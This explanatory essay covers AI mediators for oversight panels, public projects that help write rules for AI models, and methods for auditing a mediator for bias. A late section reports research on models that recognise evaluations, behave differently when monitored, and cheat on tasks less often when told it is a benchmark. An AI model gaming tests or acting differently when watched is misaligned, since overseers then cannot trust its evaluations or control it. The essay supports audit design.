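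The test covers only one topic, and the tweets date from 2016. An instruction to challenge mainstream narratives might push Grok in another direction on nuclear power or the minimum wage, so the result doesn't show that Grok leans conservative in general. The published instructions may also differ from those in use. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed a series of antisemitic posts by Grok on one line of its instructions. The programmer Simon Willison noticed in 2025 that this line was missing from the prompts xAI had published.

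The nine editing models in the first experiment mostly pushed posts on abortion towards the pro-choice side, while Grok's explanations leaned pro-life. AI mediation doesn't always push people in the same direction, so a panel can't work out which way its own mediator pushes from studies of others.

### What EU law requires

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biased edits and explanations are probably legal in the European Union. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their tests and the models' limits, but it is unclear whether they must check if a model changes the opinions that a text expresses. Developers of the largest models must also reduce "systemic risks", but the team thinks these are unlikely to include such changes. Stricter rules apply to systems *intended* to influence elections or voting, which writing tools are not. The duty to label AI-generated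 text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Digital Services Act looks more promising. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess risks to public debate and elections, and to give approved researchers access to data. But the team doubts that judges would count biased edits as such a risk without proof that the edits change people's opinions or votes, which its own study doesn't provide. An experiment on a real platform could provide it, but the platform would have to cooperate.

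These duties would not apply to a mediator that a hospital or regulator runs for its own panel. The panel would have to write its protections into the contract with the operator, such as the right to see the mediator's current instructions and to be told about any change.

### Overseers who read each other only through an AI

All of this evidence comes from political posts and paragraphs. Overseers would write about technical matters, and they might check the edits more carefully because more would be at stake, a possibility Röttger and colleagues acknowledge for writers in general. But the mechanism requires only an AI that leans slightly in one direction, members who respond to each other, and several rounds, so it could also operate outside politics.

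Such a panel would struggle to notice the problem. Each member can compare the original and edited versions of their own messages, but sees only the edited versions of everyone else's. An edit that makes a message sound 0.07 closer to release looks like a stylistic change. Only someone who can compare many originals with their edited versions can see the pattern, and by default that is the operator.

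The operator can also choose which way the AI shifts the group's opinion. If the AI's neutral point in the worked example were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the same group would end up at 0.34, on the side of delay. The operator might cause such a shift by accident, with a well-meant instruction to "keep the discussion constructive" or "take every risk seriously". If the operator is the company whose system the panel is judging, members would have good reason to suspect that the shift was deliberate.

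The simplest protection is to show each original message next to the edited one. That isn't possible if the AI rewrites messages to hide who wrote them. In that case, overseers could also give their position as a number, which the software passes on unchanged. The overseers in the example would then see an average of 0.45 beside messages that suggest an average of 0.52, and could ask why the two differ.

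## Public panels that write rules for AI models

The public has come closest to overseeing AI models by helping to write their rules. Since 2023, four projects have asked groups of people how AI should behave or how companies should use it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to steer technology, ran one with Anthropic and another with three small communities.

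| Project | Participants | Task | Input | Who or what combined it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | 1,002 US adults | Propose and vote on rules for a chatbot | 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes | Polis grouped the voters; people removed, merged and reworded statements | 75 rules, used to train a research model |
| Taiwan's assembly (2024) | 447 people | Discuss how platforms should use AI against false information | Ratings of the organisers' proposals before and after | Software ran the discussions; the organisers summarised them | Advice to the government |
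| OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank a chatbot's answers | 18,384 evaluations of answers to 1,078 prompts | Models and researchers turned the rankings into proposed rules | OpenAI adopted some of the proposals |
| Community Models | Three communities | Propose and vote on rules for their own chatbot | No counts given | Polis and a consensus score | Chatbots that members seldom used |

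### How Anthropic's public constitution came about

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI grader uses it to judge which of two answers is better. The model is then trained on those judgments. As of 2023, Anthropic's employees had chosen all the principles. To find out what the public would choose, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues invited 1,002 US adults to propose rules and vote on each other's (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

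The sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI. In trials without this filter, people had sent in confused or off-topic statements.

The moderators made the biggest cut, keeping 275 of the 1,127 statements. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project alone decided which statements to remove, using criteria agreed in advance. The criteria covered duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that seemed technically infeasible. One participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity, and the moderators removed this because the chatbot had no way to report anything. A model that can send email could report it, but the final constitution contains nothing on whether it should.

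Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The team then scored each statement $s$ by its "group-aware consensus", a simple form of bridging:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula multiplies the estimated share of each group $g$ that agrees. Suppose 95% of a group of 900 people agree with a statement, but only 70% of a group of 100 do. Overall support is 92.5%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement, which is less popular overall, would pass.

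*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that this is still a kind of majority rule, which is true within each group. The second statement passes even though 14% of people don't agree with it, and if those people are too scattered for Polis to identify as a group, the score doesn't protect them. The score also depends on the number of groups. If Polis had found four groups, 86% support in each would have scored only 0.55.

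Anthropic's constitution influenced the public one. The researchers set the cut-off so that both would contain the same number of distinct ideas, 95. They also started the vote with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference, since participants added so many statements of their own. But nine of the 21 appear among the 75 rules in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), either alone or merged with participants' statements. Five of those nine were based on Anthropic's principles. One of the five, "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", has the same wording in both constitutions.

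Participants voted for these rules, but some of the roughly 50% overlap between the two constitutions reflects what the researchers put on the ballot.

The choice of participants probably mattered too. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised countries. The American participants' constitution had no such rule, even though one of the example statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives.

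### One statement's path into training

The rule on disability shows how much happened between a participant's keyboard and the model.

1. A participant wrote: "AI should be adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities." Two similar statements asked for an AI that was accessible to disabled people and understanding of them.
2. The statements passed the moderators and the consensus cut-off.
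3. Three researchers separately merged duplicates across the whole list and settled their differences by discussion. They combined these three statements into one.
4. The team reworded the result as an instruction to pick whichever answer is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". It became rule 14.
5. In training, the AI grader used the rules to choose between pairs of answers, and the model learned to produce the kind of answer the grader preferred.

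The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but the meaning may have shifted. For example, someone who asks for an accessible AI may want a chatbot that works with a screen reader, which a rule for choosing between two pieces of text can't provide.

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Bias fell especially far for disability, and the team suggests that the public's emphasis on accessibility may be the reason. That is possible, but BBQ doesn't test accessibility, and bias also fell especially far for physical appearance, which none of the public's 75 rules mentions. Anthropic adds that training both models on the same prompts was probably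 a mistake, because some of the public's rules may not have been relevant to those prompts.

Otherwise, the models were similar. Their scores on language and mathematics tests differed by less than half a point, and people found them about equally helpful. But the public's model was more likely to answer controversial questions that have a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained the evidence at length, while the other model refused to answer.

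In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited this experiment.

### What Taiwan asked its citizens

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes the country's assembly in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In early 2024, AI-generated fake celebrities were promoting investment scams on Facebook. The government sent 200,000 random text messages asking what to do, and 447 people who mirrored the population deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament unanimously backed new laws within months, and by 2025 the scam ads were gone.

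The official record, *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, is less dramatic. It describes an afternoon of online discussion on 23 March 2024 about how large platforms should use AI to keep information trustworthy. Scams were at most part of that subject. The text messages produced 1,760 valid responses, less than 1% of the number sent. The organisers matched participants to the population by gender, age and region, but 88% of participants had at least a college degree, so the group did not mirror Taiwan's education levels, although Tang claims it did.

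The participants discussed proposals that the organisers had prepared, rather than writing rules themselves. They put questions to experts and rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions. A platform developed at Stanford managed speaking turns and encouraged quiet members to speak. Tang emphasises that the AI only facilitated, and that people had to convince the others at their table.

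Support for most proposals fell slightly after the discussion. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data fell the most, from 83% to 56%. This suggests that people had started to see the difficulties, although the survey can't show whether they were right. Giving platforms primary responsibility for trustworthy information had 85% support, and giving it to the government had 86%. People could support both, so the assembly did not answer its main question.

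The ministry links the results to an anti-fraud bill that bans fraudulent advertisements and requires labels on deepfakes. But it describes the bill as a recently proposed draft that matched public expectations, which is a weaker claim than Tang's suggestion that the assembly led to the law. The assembly may have made the bill easier to pass. If the scam ads did disappear, the law's duties on platforms are more likely to be the direct cause than the assembly.

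### OpenAI's use of models to interpret the public

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on contentious subjects and explained the rankings. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* lists a total of 1,012 people and 18,384 evaluations.

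Ranking answers is easier for participants than drafting principles, but the mediator then has to work out which rule a ranking implies. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with people's. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

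The 80% doesn't show that people agree with the document to that extent. As OpenAI points out, the model had learned from data on human preferences before it applied the Model Spec, so it may have ranked some answers the way people would, whatever the document said. The document is also vague enough that another model might apply it differently.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the AI to pick up indirect hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Proposals from both methods went to an internal review, which adopted some, postponed others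 and rejected the rest. OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals captured what they meant.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) went back to the data and, in *CoVal*, published about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. Participants had written some criteria and rated others that OpenAI supplied. Language models removed unusable criteria, then merged and reworded the rest, with human review, into a core list of at most four criteria per prompt.

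Merging criteria could weaken what participants had asked for. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to point out patriarchal power dynamics and drawbacks for women, and another was to include benefits and harms to women. On this point, the core list has only "Mention how polygyny affects gender equality," which an answer could satisfy without naming any harm. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core list often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also published the full list, so anyone can check what the merging removed.

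### Three communities and their own chatbots

Both companies' projects relied on the company to act on the result. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* lets a group apply its constitution without retraining a model. Members propose and vote on rules through Polis, and the rules with high group-aware consensus form the constitution. For each question, an existing model drafts an answer using the relevant rules, checks the draft against the constitution and revises it.

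The communities included journalists in Sri Lanka, digital influencers in Nigeria, and people returning to society after long prison sentences. The former prisoners wanted the chatbot to always prioritize legal counsel over contact with a parole officer. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them, so the standard advice to talk to a professional can put a former prisoner at risk.

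All three groups finished their constitutions but then made little use of the chatbots, so these trials provide little evidence of how well the rules worked. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people using AI on their own can tell it what they want, and that collective rules matter more where individuals lack that control, such as in a hospital's AI triage or a court's case management. This conclusion seems sensible, though the project didn't test it.

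### Tang's case for a Community Notes for AI

Drawing on Taiwan's experience, Tang objects that a few companies now decide behind closed doors how AI systems used all over the world should behave. Social media platforms once moderated content the same way, with global rules and central teams, and failed to cope with local circumstances. Community Notes, with its bridging rule, gave users some of that power, and Tang wants AI companies to make a similar change. They would publish their rules clause by clause, and models would cite the clause behind an answer. Communities would have their own assistants, trained on feedback that rewards answers acceptable to people with opposing views, and representative citizen bodies would oversee these assistants.

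Tang expects critics to object that all this would be slow, hard to coordinate and inconsistent. Tang replies that published rules and citations let outsiders find mistakes sooner, which speeds up improvement. This is plausible for mistakes that outsiders can see, but most conversations with a chatbot are private, whereas thousands of people can judge a public post on X. A Community Notes for AI would need users to donate their conversations, or testers to produce new ones. Citations don't solve this problem, because a model can cite a rule and still break it.

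The comparison also fits less well in one respect than it did when Tang wrote in November 2025. At that time, people still wrote most Community Notes. X's own AI writer has since taken over much of that work. Users still vote on the notes, but the company has gained much of the power to decide what they vote on.

### What participants know and what they agree on

Members of the public may not know enough to write good rules for AI. Anthropic's screening and Taiwan's briefing materials were meant to address this, and Taiwanese participants answered about half a question more correctly, on average, after their afternoon session than before it. A few hours won't teach anyone how training works. But the rule about parole officers shows that participants may know things that AI developers don't, so a panel could decide what an AI should do for people like its members and leave engineers to work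 out how.

Vague agreement is a harder problem. Under the public constitution, the model should choose the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities". Few people would vote against these rules, but they are too vague to settle a dispute. Two of the example statements addressed whether the common good or individual liberty should come first. Neither won enough support across the two groups, so the public constitution leaves the question open. Selecting rules by consensus tends to produce this result because the questions that most need a decision are often the ones that divide people.

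*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording such disagreements. A national model's constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's version beside the main one, and the same committee would draft both so that the minority's version wouldn't be poorly written by comparison. Developers would still have to decide what the model does when the versions conflict.

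Beltoft and colleagues also simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 to test whether malicious people could take over the process. The process withstood attempts to insert harmful rules until more than 55% of citizens were malicious. That result depends on giving developers half the committee's seats and assuming that none of them is malicious. When developers had a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three quarters of citizens were malicious, nearly every rule adopted was harmful. The simulation offers little evidence about a committee that has to restrain the developers.

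### Who has the final say in 2026

Claude's constitution is again entirely Anthropic's own work. The company published a new 79-page version in January 2026 and says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, to follow the constitution's values. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) criticizes the new version for not mentioning the 2023 experiment or using its lessons. He argues that Anthropic showed public participation is feasible and in some respects produces better results, then wrote the new constitution without it.

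The evidence that having the public write the rules produces better results is thin, since it rests mainly on one test of bias. Abiri's other argument, that transparency is different from legitimacy, doesn't depend on this evidence. A company that publishes its rules lets people read them, but doesn't become accountable to the people they affect. A public constitution doesn't solve this problem if the company can replace it at will.

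OpenAI also makes the final decision. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback it is investing in. An internal review has some justification, because participants ranked answers to individual prompts without necessarily considering wider effects, such as whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. But the company that weighs these risks also sells the product, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that AI companies don't seem to have strong incentives to give up control of their models. A company could at least promise in advance to adopt each proposal or publish its reasons for refusing. OpenAI did part of this by publishing lists of the changes it had and hadn't adopted.

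### Writing a rule and checking conduct

Writing a constitution, even a binding one, would not make panel members overseers, because overseers need to know what a system does. Anthropic's participants saw no examples of the model's behaviour when they proposed their rules, and the evaluations didn't directly measure whether the trained model followed them. The model could have broken rule 14 in every conversation with a disabled user without the panel finding out. Huang and colleagues leave measuring compliance to future research.

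OpenAI's later work comes closer to checking conduct, because its criteria apply to particular prompts. Hitzig and colleagues used these criteria to score models' answers, then asked people to rank new answers. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores are useful for comparing models across many prompts, but too unreliable to decide whether a single answer is acceptable.

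A panel could check rule 14 properly by giving disabled users a random sample of the model's answers and asking them what went wrong. It would need access to the model and its conversations, and the authority to have faults corrected. Anthropic and OpenAI did not give their participants this access or authority.

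## How to test a mediator for bias and steering

The people who helped write rules for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no way to check whether the models followed them. A panel that relies on an AI mediator has a similar problem, because a biased summary reads much like a fair one. Most available tests are for bias, which is easier to measure than steering.

| Test | Needs | Catches | Misses |
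|---|---|---|---|
| Compare positions before and after | A score at both points | Shifts in one direction | What caused a shift in people's views |
| Mirror the inputs | Matched opinions for both sides | A lean towards one side | Vagueness that affects both sides equally |
| Run groups without a mediator | Many comparable decisions | Steering of any kind | Small effects |
| Give several models the same inputs | Access to rival models | One model's quirks | Biases that models share |
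| Remove prompt lines | The full prompt | Instructions that cause bias | Biases from training |
| Ask members if the text represents them | Members' time | Misread or missing views | Views the mediator has already changed |
| Trace claims to contributions | The original contributions | Invented or dropped opinions | Changes of emphasis |
| Publish ballots for a recount | Members' consent | Counting errors | Agenda power |

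### Positions before and after

When a mediator edits messages, an auditor can score each message before and after the edit, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with tweets. Any consistent difference comes from the edit or from the scoring method. Changes in people's views are harder to interpret, because discussion changes minds even without a mediator.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes an AI facilitator that researchers tested with 894 people. They told it to stay neutral on contested motions, but in both live studies participants moved towards the motions by 0.15 on a five-point scale. The facilitator may have caused this small shift, but so may good arguments or a tendency to warm to any proposal under discussion. Reversing the motions would help to distinguish these causes. If support rises both for "The city should ban cars" and for "The city should keep allowing cars", people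 are probably responding to the wording. If opinion on cars moves the same way whichever motion they discuss, the cause is more likely to be the arguments or the facilitator. Only a control group can separate those two.

### A panel split three to two and its mirror image

Suppose three of five overseers want to release an AI system and two want to delay it. A mediator drafts a group statement, and the auditor scores it from 0 (delay) to 1 (release). The auditor then gives the mediator a mirrored panel, with two for release and three for delay.

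The easiest way to build both panels is to start with six opinions of similar length, confidence and quality, three for release and three for delay. Leaving out one opinion for delay produces the original split, and leaving out one for release produces its mirror image. This avoids rewriting an opinion to argue the other side, which could weaken it. The auditor can leave out any of the three opinions on a side, so the six yield three panels of each kind.

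If the mediator treats both sides alike, the score should flip around the midpoint. A statement that scores 0.60 for the original panel should score 0.40 for the mirrored one. With $a$ as the original score and $b$ as the mirrored one, the auditor can calculate two numbers:

$$\text{lean} = \frac{a+b}{2} - 0.5, \qquad \text{responsiveness} = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

| Mediator | Three for release, two for delay ($a$) | Two for release, three for delay ($b$) | Lean | Responsiveness |
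|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Favours release | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Ignores the members | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Always vague | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The mediator that favours release writes a statement leaning towards release even when most members want a delay. The score does drop by 0.20 when the majority changes, so an auditor who checked only whether the mediator responds to the members would see nothing wrong. The vague mediator has no lean, but the panel can't tell from its statements which side is larger.

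A failure to flip can have causes other than steering. The opinions for release may have been better written, or the mediator may favour whichever opinion it reads first. The auditor can check by shuffling the opinions, repeating the test with a second set of six opinions, and asking "Should we delay?" instead of "Should we release?"

Sometimes the panel wants an asymmetry between release and delay. If its rules require four votes out of five for release, the mediator should recommend delay for both panels. The panel therefore has to write down its decision rule before the audit.

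The auditor also needs to repeat each run, since language models can give different answers to an identical prompt. Suppose the mediator sides with the majority in 16 of 20 runs when the majority wants release, but in only 8 of 20 when it wants delay. If the mediator treated both sides alike, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time. That is good evidence that the mediator favors release when given these six opinions, but another 1,000 runs on them wouldn't show whether it does so in other cases, so a proper audit needs many different cases.

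Refusals can also hide bias. OpenAI advises outside evaluators to explain how they checked for refusals that obscure the behaviour they are testing. In a mirrored test, the auditor should count refusals separately for each side, because a mediator that more often declines to draft statements in favour of delay is biased even if its finished drafts are fair.

### How many decisions a live comparison needs

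A randomised comparison with unmediated groups is the most direct test of steering. It works even if nobody knows how the mediator influences people, as in the charity experiment. Adding groups with a human mediator can show whether any steering is specific to AI. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on a platform with automated moderation. Opinions shifted similarly in all three.

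The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose a panel without a mediator approves 50% of the AI systems it reviews, and the auditor wants to detect a mediator that raises this to 55%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. With approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of decisions in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

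The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Larger shifts need far fewer decisions.

| Approval rises from 50% to | Decisions in each arm | Time needed at one decision a week |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,560 | 60 years |
| 60% | 385 | 15 years |
| 70% | 91 | 3.5 years |
| 80% | 36 | 1.4 years |

Most oversight panels will never make 3,120 decisions. If a panel stopped after 50 decisions in each arm, it would have about an 8% chance of detecting the five-point shift. A report of "no significant steering" would then be almost no evidence against a shift of that size, which would let through five extra systems in every 100.

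Enlarging the panel doesn't solve the problem, because each group decision is one observation, however many people take part. Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 participants but had only 281 groups, or about 70 for each type of facilitation. Among unaided groups, 31% chose the best city. Facilitation would have had to raise that share by about 23 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

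Parisi and colleagues also treated the group as the unit when they planned their sample. By their formula, which corrected for multiple comparisons, their two studies needed 86 and 264 groups, but they had 68 and 225.

Auditors can learn more from a small sample by asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers and adjusting for each group's average rating before discussion. If groups' average ratings before and after discussion have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment cuts the required number of groups by 64%. Even then, auditors would need years of data from a panel that meets once a month to detect a small shift.

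### Replaying recorded cases

An auditor can supplement live comparisons by replaying old cases. The panel stores the contributions, prompts, outputs and votes from each decision. The auditor then reruns the contributions through the mediator with one thing changed, such as the order of the opinions or the model.

Replay needs fewer cases because it compares both versions of a mediator on the same cases. Suppose that in 10% of cases only the new version recommends release, and in 5% only the old one does. The net shift is again five points, but about 470 recorded cases are enough to detect it with the same power. Few panels have that many, but several could pool their records if members consent.

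Real cases also make better test material than invented ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that handwritten test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, and suggest supplementing them with real conversations.

Replay can't show how people would have reacted to a different text. This matters more for a facilitator in a live chat, where one changed message could change everything that follows, than for a mediator that drafts one statement. A small live experiment could provide some of this evidence. If replay shows that summaries lean towards release by 0.07, the auditor could give each member either a slanted or an even-handed summary of the same case and measure how much the slant changes their judgments.

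### Other models and shorter prompts

If four models summarise a discussion in much the same way and a fifth leaves out the security objections, the fifth deserves a closer look. Agreement between models is less informative. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families had largely similar biases, perhaps because developers train them on overlapping data from the internet. Suppose five models each push a group's messages towards release by between 0.06 and 0.09. Their results appear to confirm each other, although all five models are biased. The auditor can find a shared bias only by comparing the outputs with the members' original words or with summaries written by people, ideally from both camps.

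Removing lines from the prompt helps locate the cause of a bias, as it did with Grok's explanations of posts. But removing one line at a time can miss lines with overlapping effects. Suppose a prompt says both "Keep the tone constructive" and "Focus on solutions", and either line alone is enough to soften objections. Removing one changes nothing, so both seem harmless. An auditor can test all 16 combinations of four lines, but ten lines have 1,024 combinations, so the auditor has to remove lines from a long prompt in blocks. If the bias remains after the auditor removes every optional line, it probably comes from the model's training or from an instruction the auditor hasn't seen.

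### Checks against members' own words and votes

Members know best what they meant, so an auditor should ask them which of their points the text leaves out. The auditor can check that answer, whereas members may say yes out of politeness if asked whether the text represents them. Members should also compare the text with what they wrote at the start, since a persuasive draft may have changed what they remember thinking.

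A stricter test is a blind comparison, in which the mediator drafts one statement with a member's opinion and one without it, and the member picks the one that represents them better. If members pick the statement drafted with their opinion only about half the time, the mediator is making little use of what they wrote. The panel would have to add up choices from many members and cases, because leaving out one opinion made only a small difference in the experiments that led to the Habermas Machine.

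An auditor can trace each claim in the statement back to a contribution, which exposes opinions the mediator made up. The auditor can also check whether each contribution appears in the statement, which exposes omissions. A random sample is often enough for this second check. If the mediator drops or distorts 5% of contributions, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those. But a sample that size will probably miss a single lost warning among 1,000 contributions, so warnings need a separate check.

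Merging opinions in layers also makes each one easier to trace. Tessler and colleagues describe 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. A mediator merges the opinions at each table into a statement, then merges those statements ten at a time until one remains. This produces 111 statements, each based on only ten texts. To follow one opinion to the final statement, a resident reads three sets of ten texts instead of 1,000 opinions. The audits of representation that De and colleagues ran on lists of questions address a different problem. They check whether a large enough group has nothing on the final list.

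Published ballots let anyone repeat the count, but they can compromise privacy. Sixteen drafts can be ranked in about 21 trillion ways, so a full ranking can identify the person who submitted it or let someone prove to a boss how they voted. Publishing only the head-to-head totals protects members better and still lets outsiders apply the Schulze method, but they have to trust the totals. If the mediator predicts votes, the panel should also collect some real rankings and publish how often the predictions were wrong for each camp.

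A recount can't reveal whether the mediator kept a popular option off the ballot. The panel would have to save the rejected drafts too.

### Why satisfaction and agreement are poor alarms

User satisfaction may not reveal steering, though operators may be tempted to rely on it because it is easy to measure. In the charity experiment, participants preferred the AI facilitators even though the facilitators may have moved money away from one charity. Parisi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users' satisfaction was a poor guide to how well they reasoned or performed.

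A mediator can lower agreement and satisfaction among overseers by informing them fully. Suppose all five overseers favour release until Carla reports a security flaw. A mediator that passes on her report in full may leave the panel split three to two and unhappy, while one that softens it may keep the panel unanimous and satisfied. An alarm triggered by low agreement or satisfaction would flag the first mediator, even though it is the better one.

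Satisfaction ratings are more useful when the auditor breaks them down by camp. If supporters of release rate the summaries 4.5 out of 5 on average, supporters of delay rate them 3, and this gap appears in case after case, the auditor should check whether the mediator favors release.

### When a model recognises the test

All these tests assume the mediator behaves the same way in tests as in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* defines evaluation awareness as the ability of leading AI systems to detect when someone is testing them. A mediator might easily recognise a mirrored test by its tidy opinions, balanced sides and contested subject.

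A December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute on a related problem, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let overseers catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026), in 96% of runs one model considered whether it was being evaluated, and models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them.

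Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled safety decisions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Stating a false purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from stating the true one.

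A small, tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. That line also revealed some of the test's purpose, so the two findings may be compatible. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% and 53%), so an auditor can't assume that a new version will react to tests as the old one did.

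Both experiments involved agents carrying out tasks, and there is no known study of a mediator that recognises a test for bias. The risk is still real enough to affect how auditors design their tests. They can use recorded cases, mix them with live work, and give the mediator the two halves of a mirrored pair in separate sessions. They can also compare the average lean of the mediator's statements in tests with the average lean in live use on similar cases. If the two clearly differ, the test results are a poor guide to the statements the panel receives.

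### Operators, members and outsiders

The operator can run the most thorough audit because it has the prompts, the original messages and the logs. AI companies already combine several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. But an operator may not want to find a bias that benefits it. Even an honest operator can spoil a test by adjusting the mediator until it passes, so someone else should keep a set of test cases that the operator never sees.

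Members can check their own contributions without anyone's permission. If the mediator rewrites their messages, they can keep copies of the originals and exchange them after the decision. Five members who do this can see every edit to their messages. But members have little time to check, and those who got the result they wanted may see little reason to.

Outsiders have no stake in the panel's decision, but they depend on others for access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need the same access as employees, partly because many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself. Apollo is working towards this role, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point applies well to mediators because an operator can change the prompt the day after a successful audit. Outsiders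 need to know which version is in use and to repeat the main tests after every change.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms. But Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a commitment to support an independent body for researchers' access to data. A panel's contract with its operator should cover access for auditors too.

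### A published rule that anyone can check

Some jobs don't need a language model, and an audit is then much simpler. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, propose a rule for choosing which arguments voters see before a binding vote. It never reads the arguments. Participants endorse arguments and mark which other arguments each one supports or rebuts, and the rule calculates a score from these public records:

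$$\text{score}(j) = E(j) + \alpha \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{supported}} w_{jk}\,E(k) + \beta \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{rebutted}} w_{jk}\,E(k)$$

Here $E(j)$ is the number of endorsements for argument $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of each link, and the sums cover the arguments that $j$ supports or rebuts. Each voter can choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In one example, the argument that night buses reduce drink-driving has 31 endorsements and rebuts a noise complaint with nine. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a link weight of 1, it scores 31 + 4.5 = 35.5, a calculation that anyone with the records can repeat.

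The rule has to pass seven tests, most of which a program could run automatically:

- The same records and settings always produce the same list.
- Changing an unrelated argument doesn't change an argument's score.
- Swapping the authors' names leaves the ranking unchanged.
- Replacing each argument's text with a code leaves the list unchanged.
- An auditor can rebuild any past list from the archive.
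- Every score breaks down into parts that match public records.
- Voters can change their own settings and get a different, equally correct list.

A language model that ranks arguments by reading them fails the test with codes by design. The facilitator in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* falls in between. It follows a rulebook that people can read and cites rules for each decision. An auditor can check whether the cited rules fit the decision, but a citation written by a model doesn't prove that the rule determined the decision.

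Syed and colleagues tested their rule in about 17,000 simulated runs with software agents, so the results are weak evidence of how people would use it. The rule's lists covered only about three percentage points fewer of the available reasons than a benchmark method that could read labels on the arguments. But the rule covered no more reasons than a random selection when every submission contained a real reason, and did better only when some submissions contained none.

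A rule that is easy to audit can still be easy to exploit. When a coalition of one-quarter of voters flooded the system with similar arguments, coverage fell from 81% to 34%. Weighting each link by the number of people behind it raised coverage to 44%.

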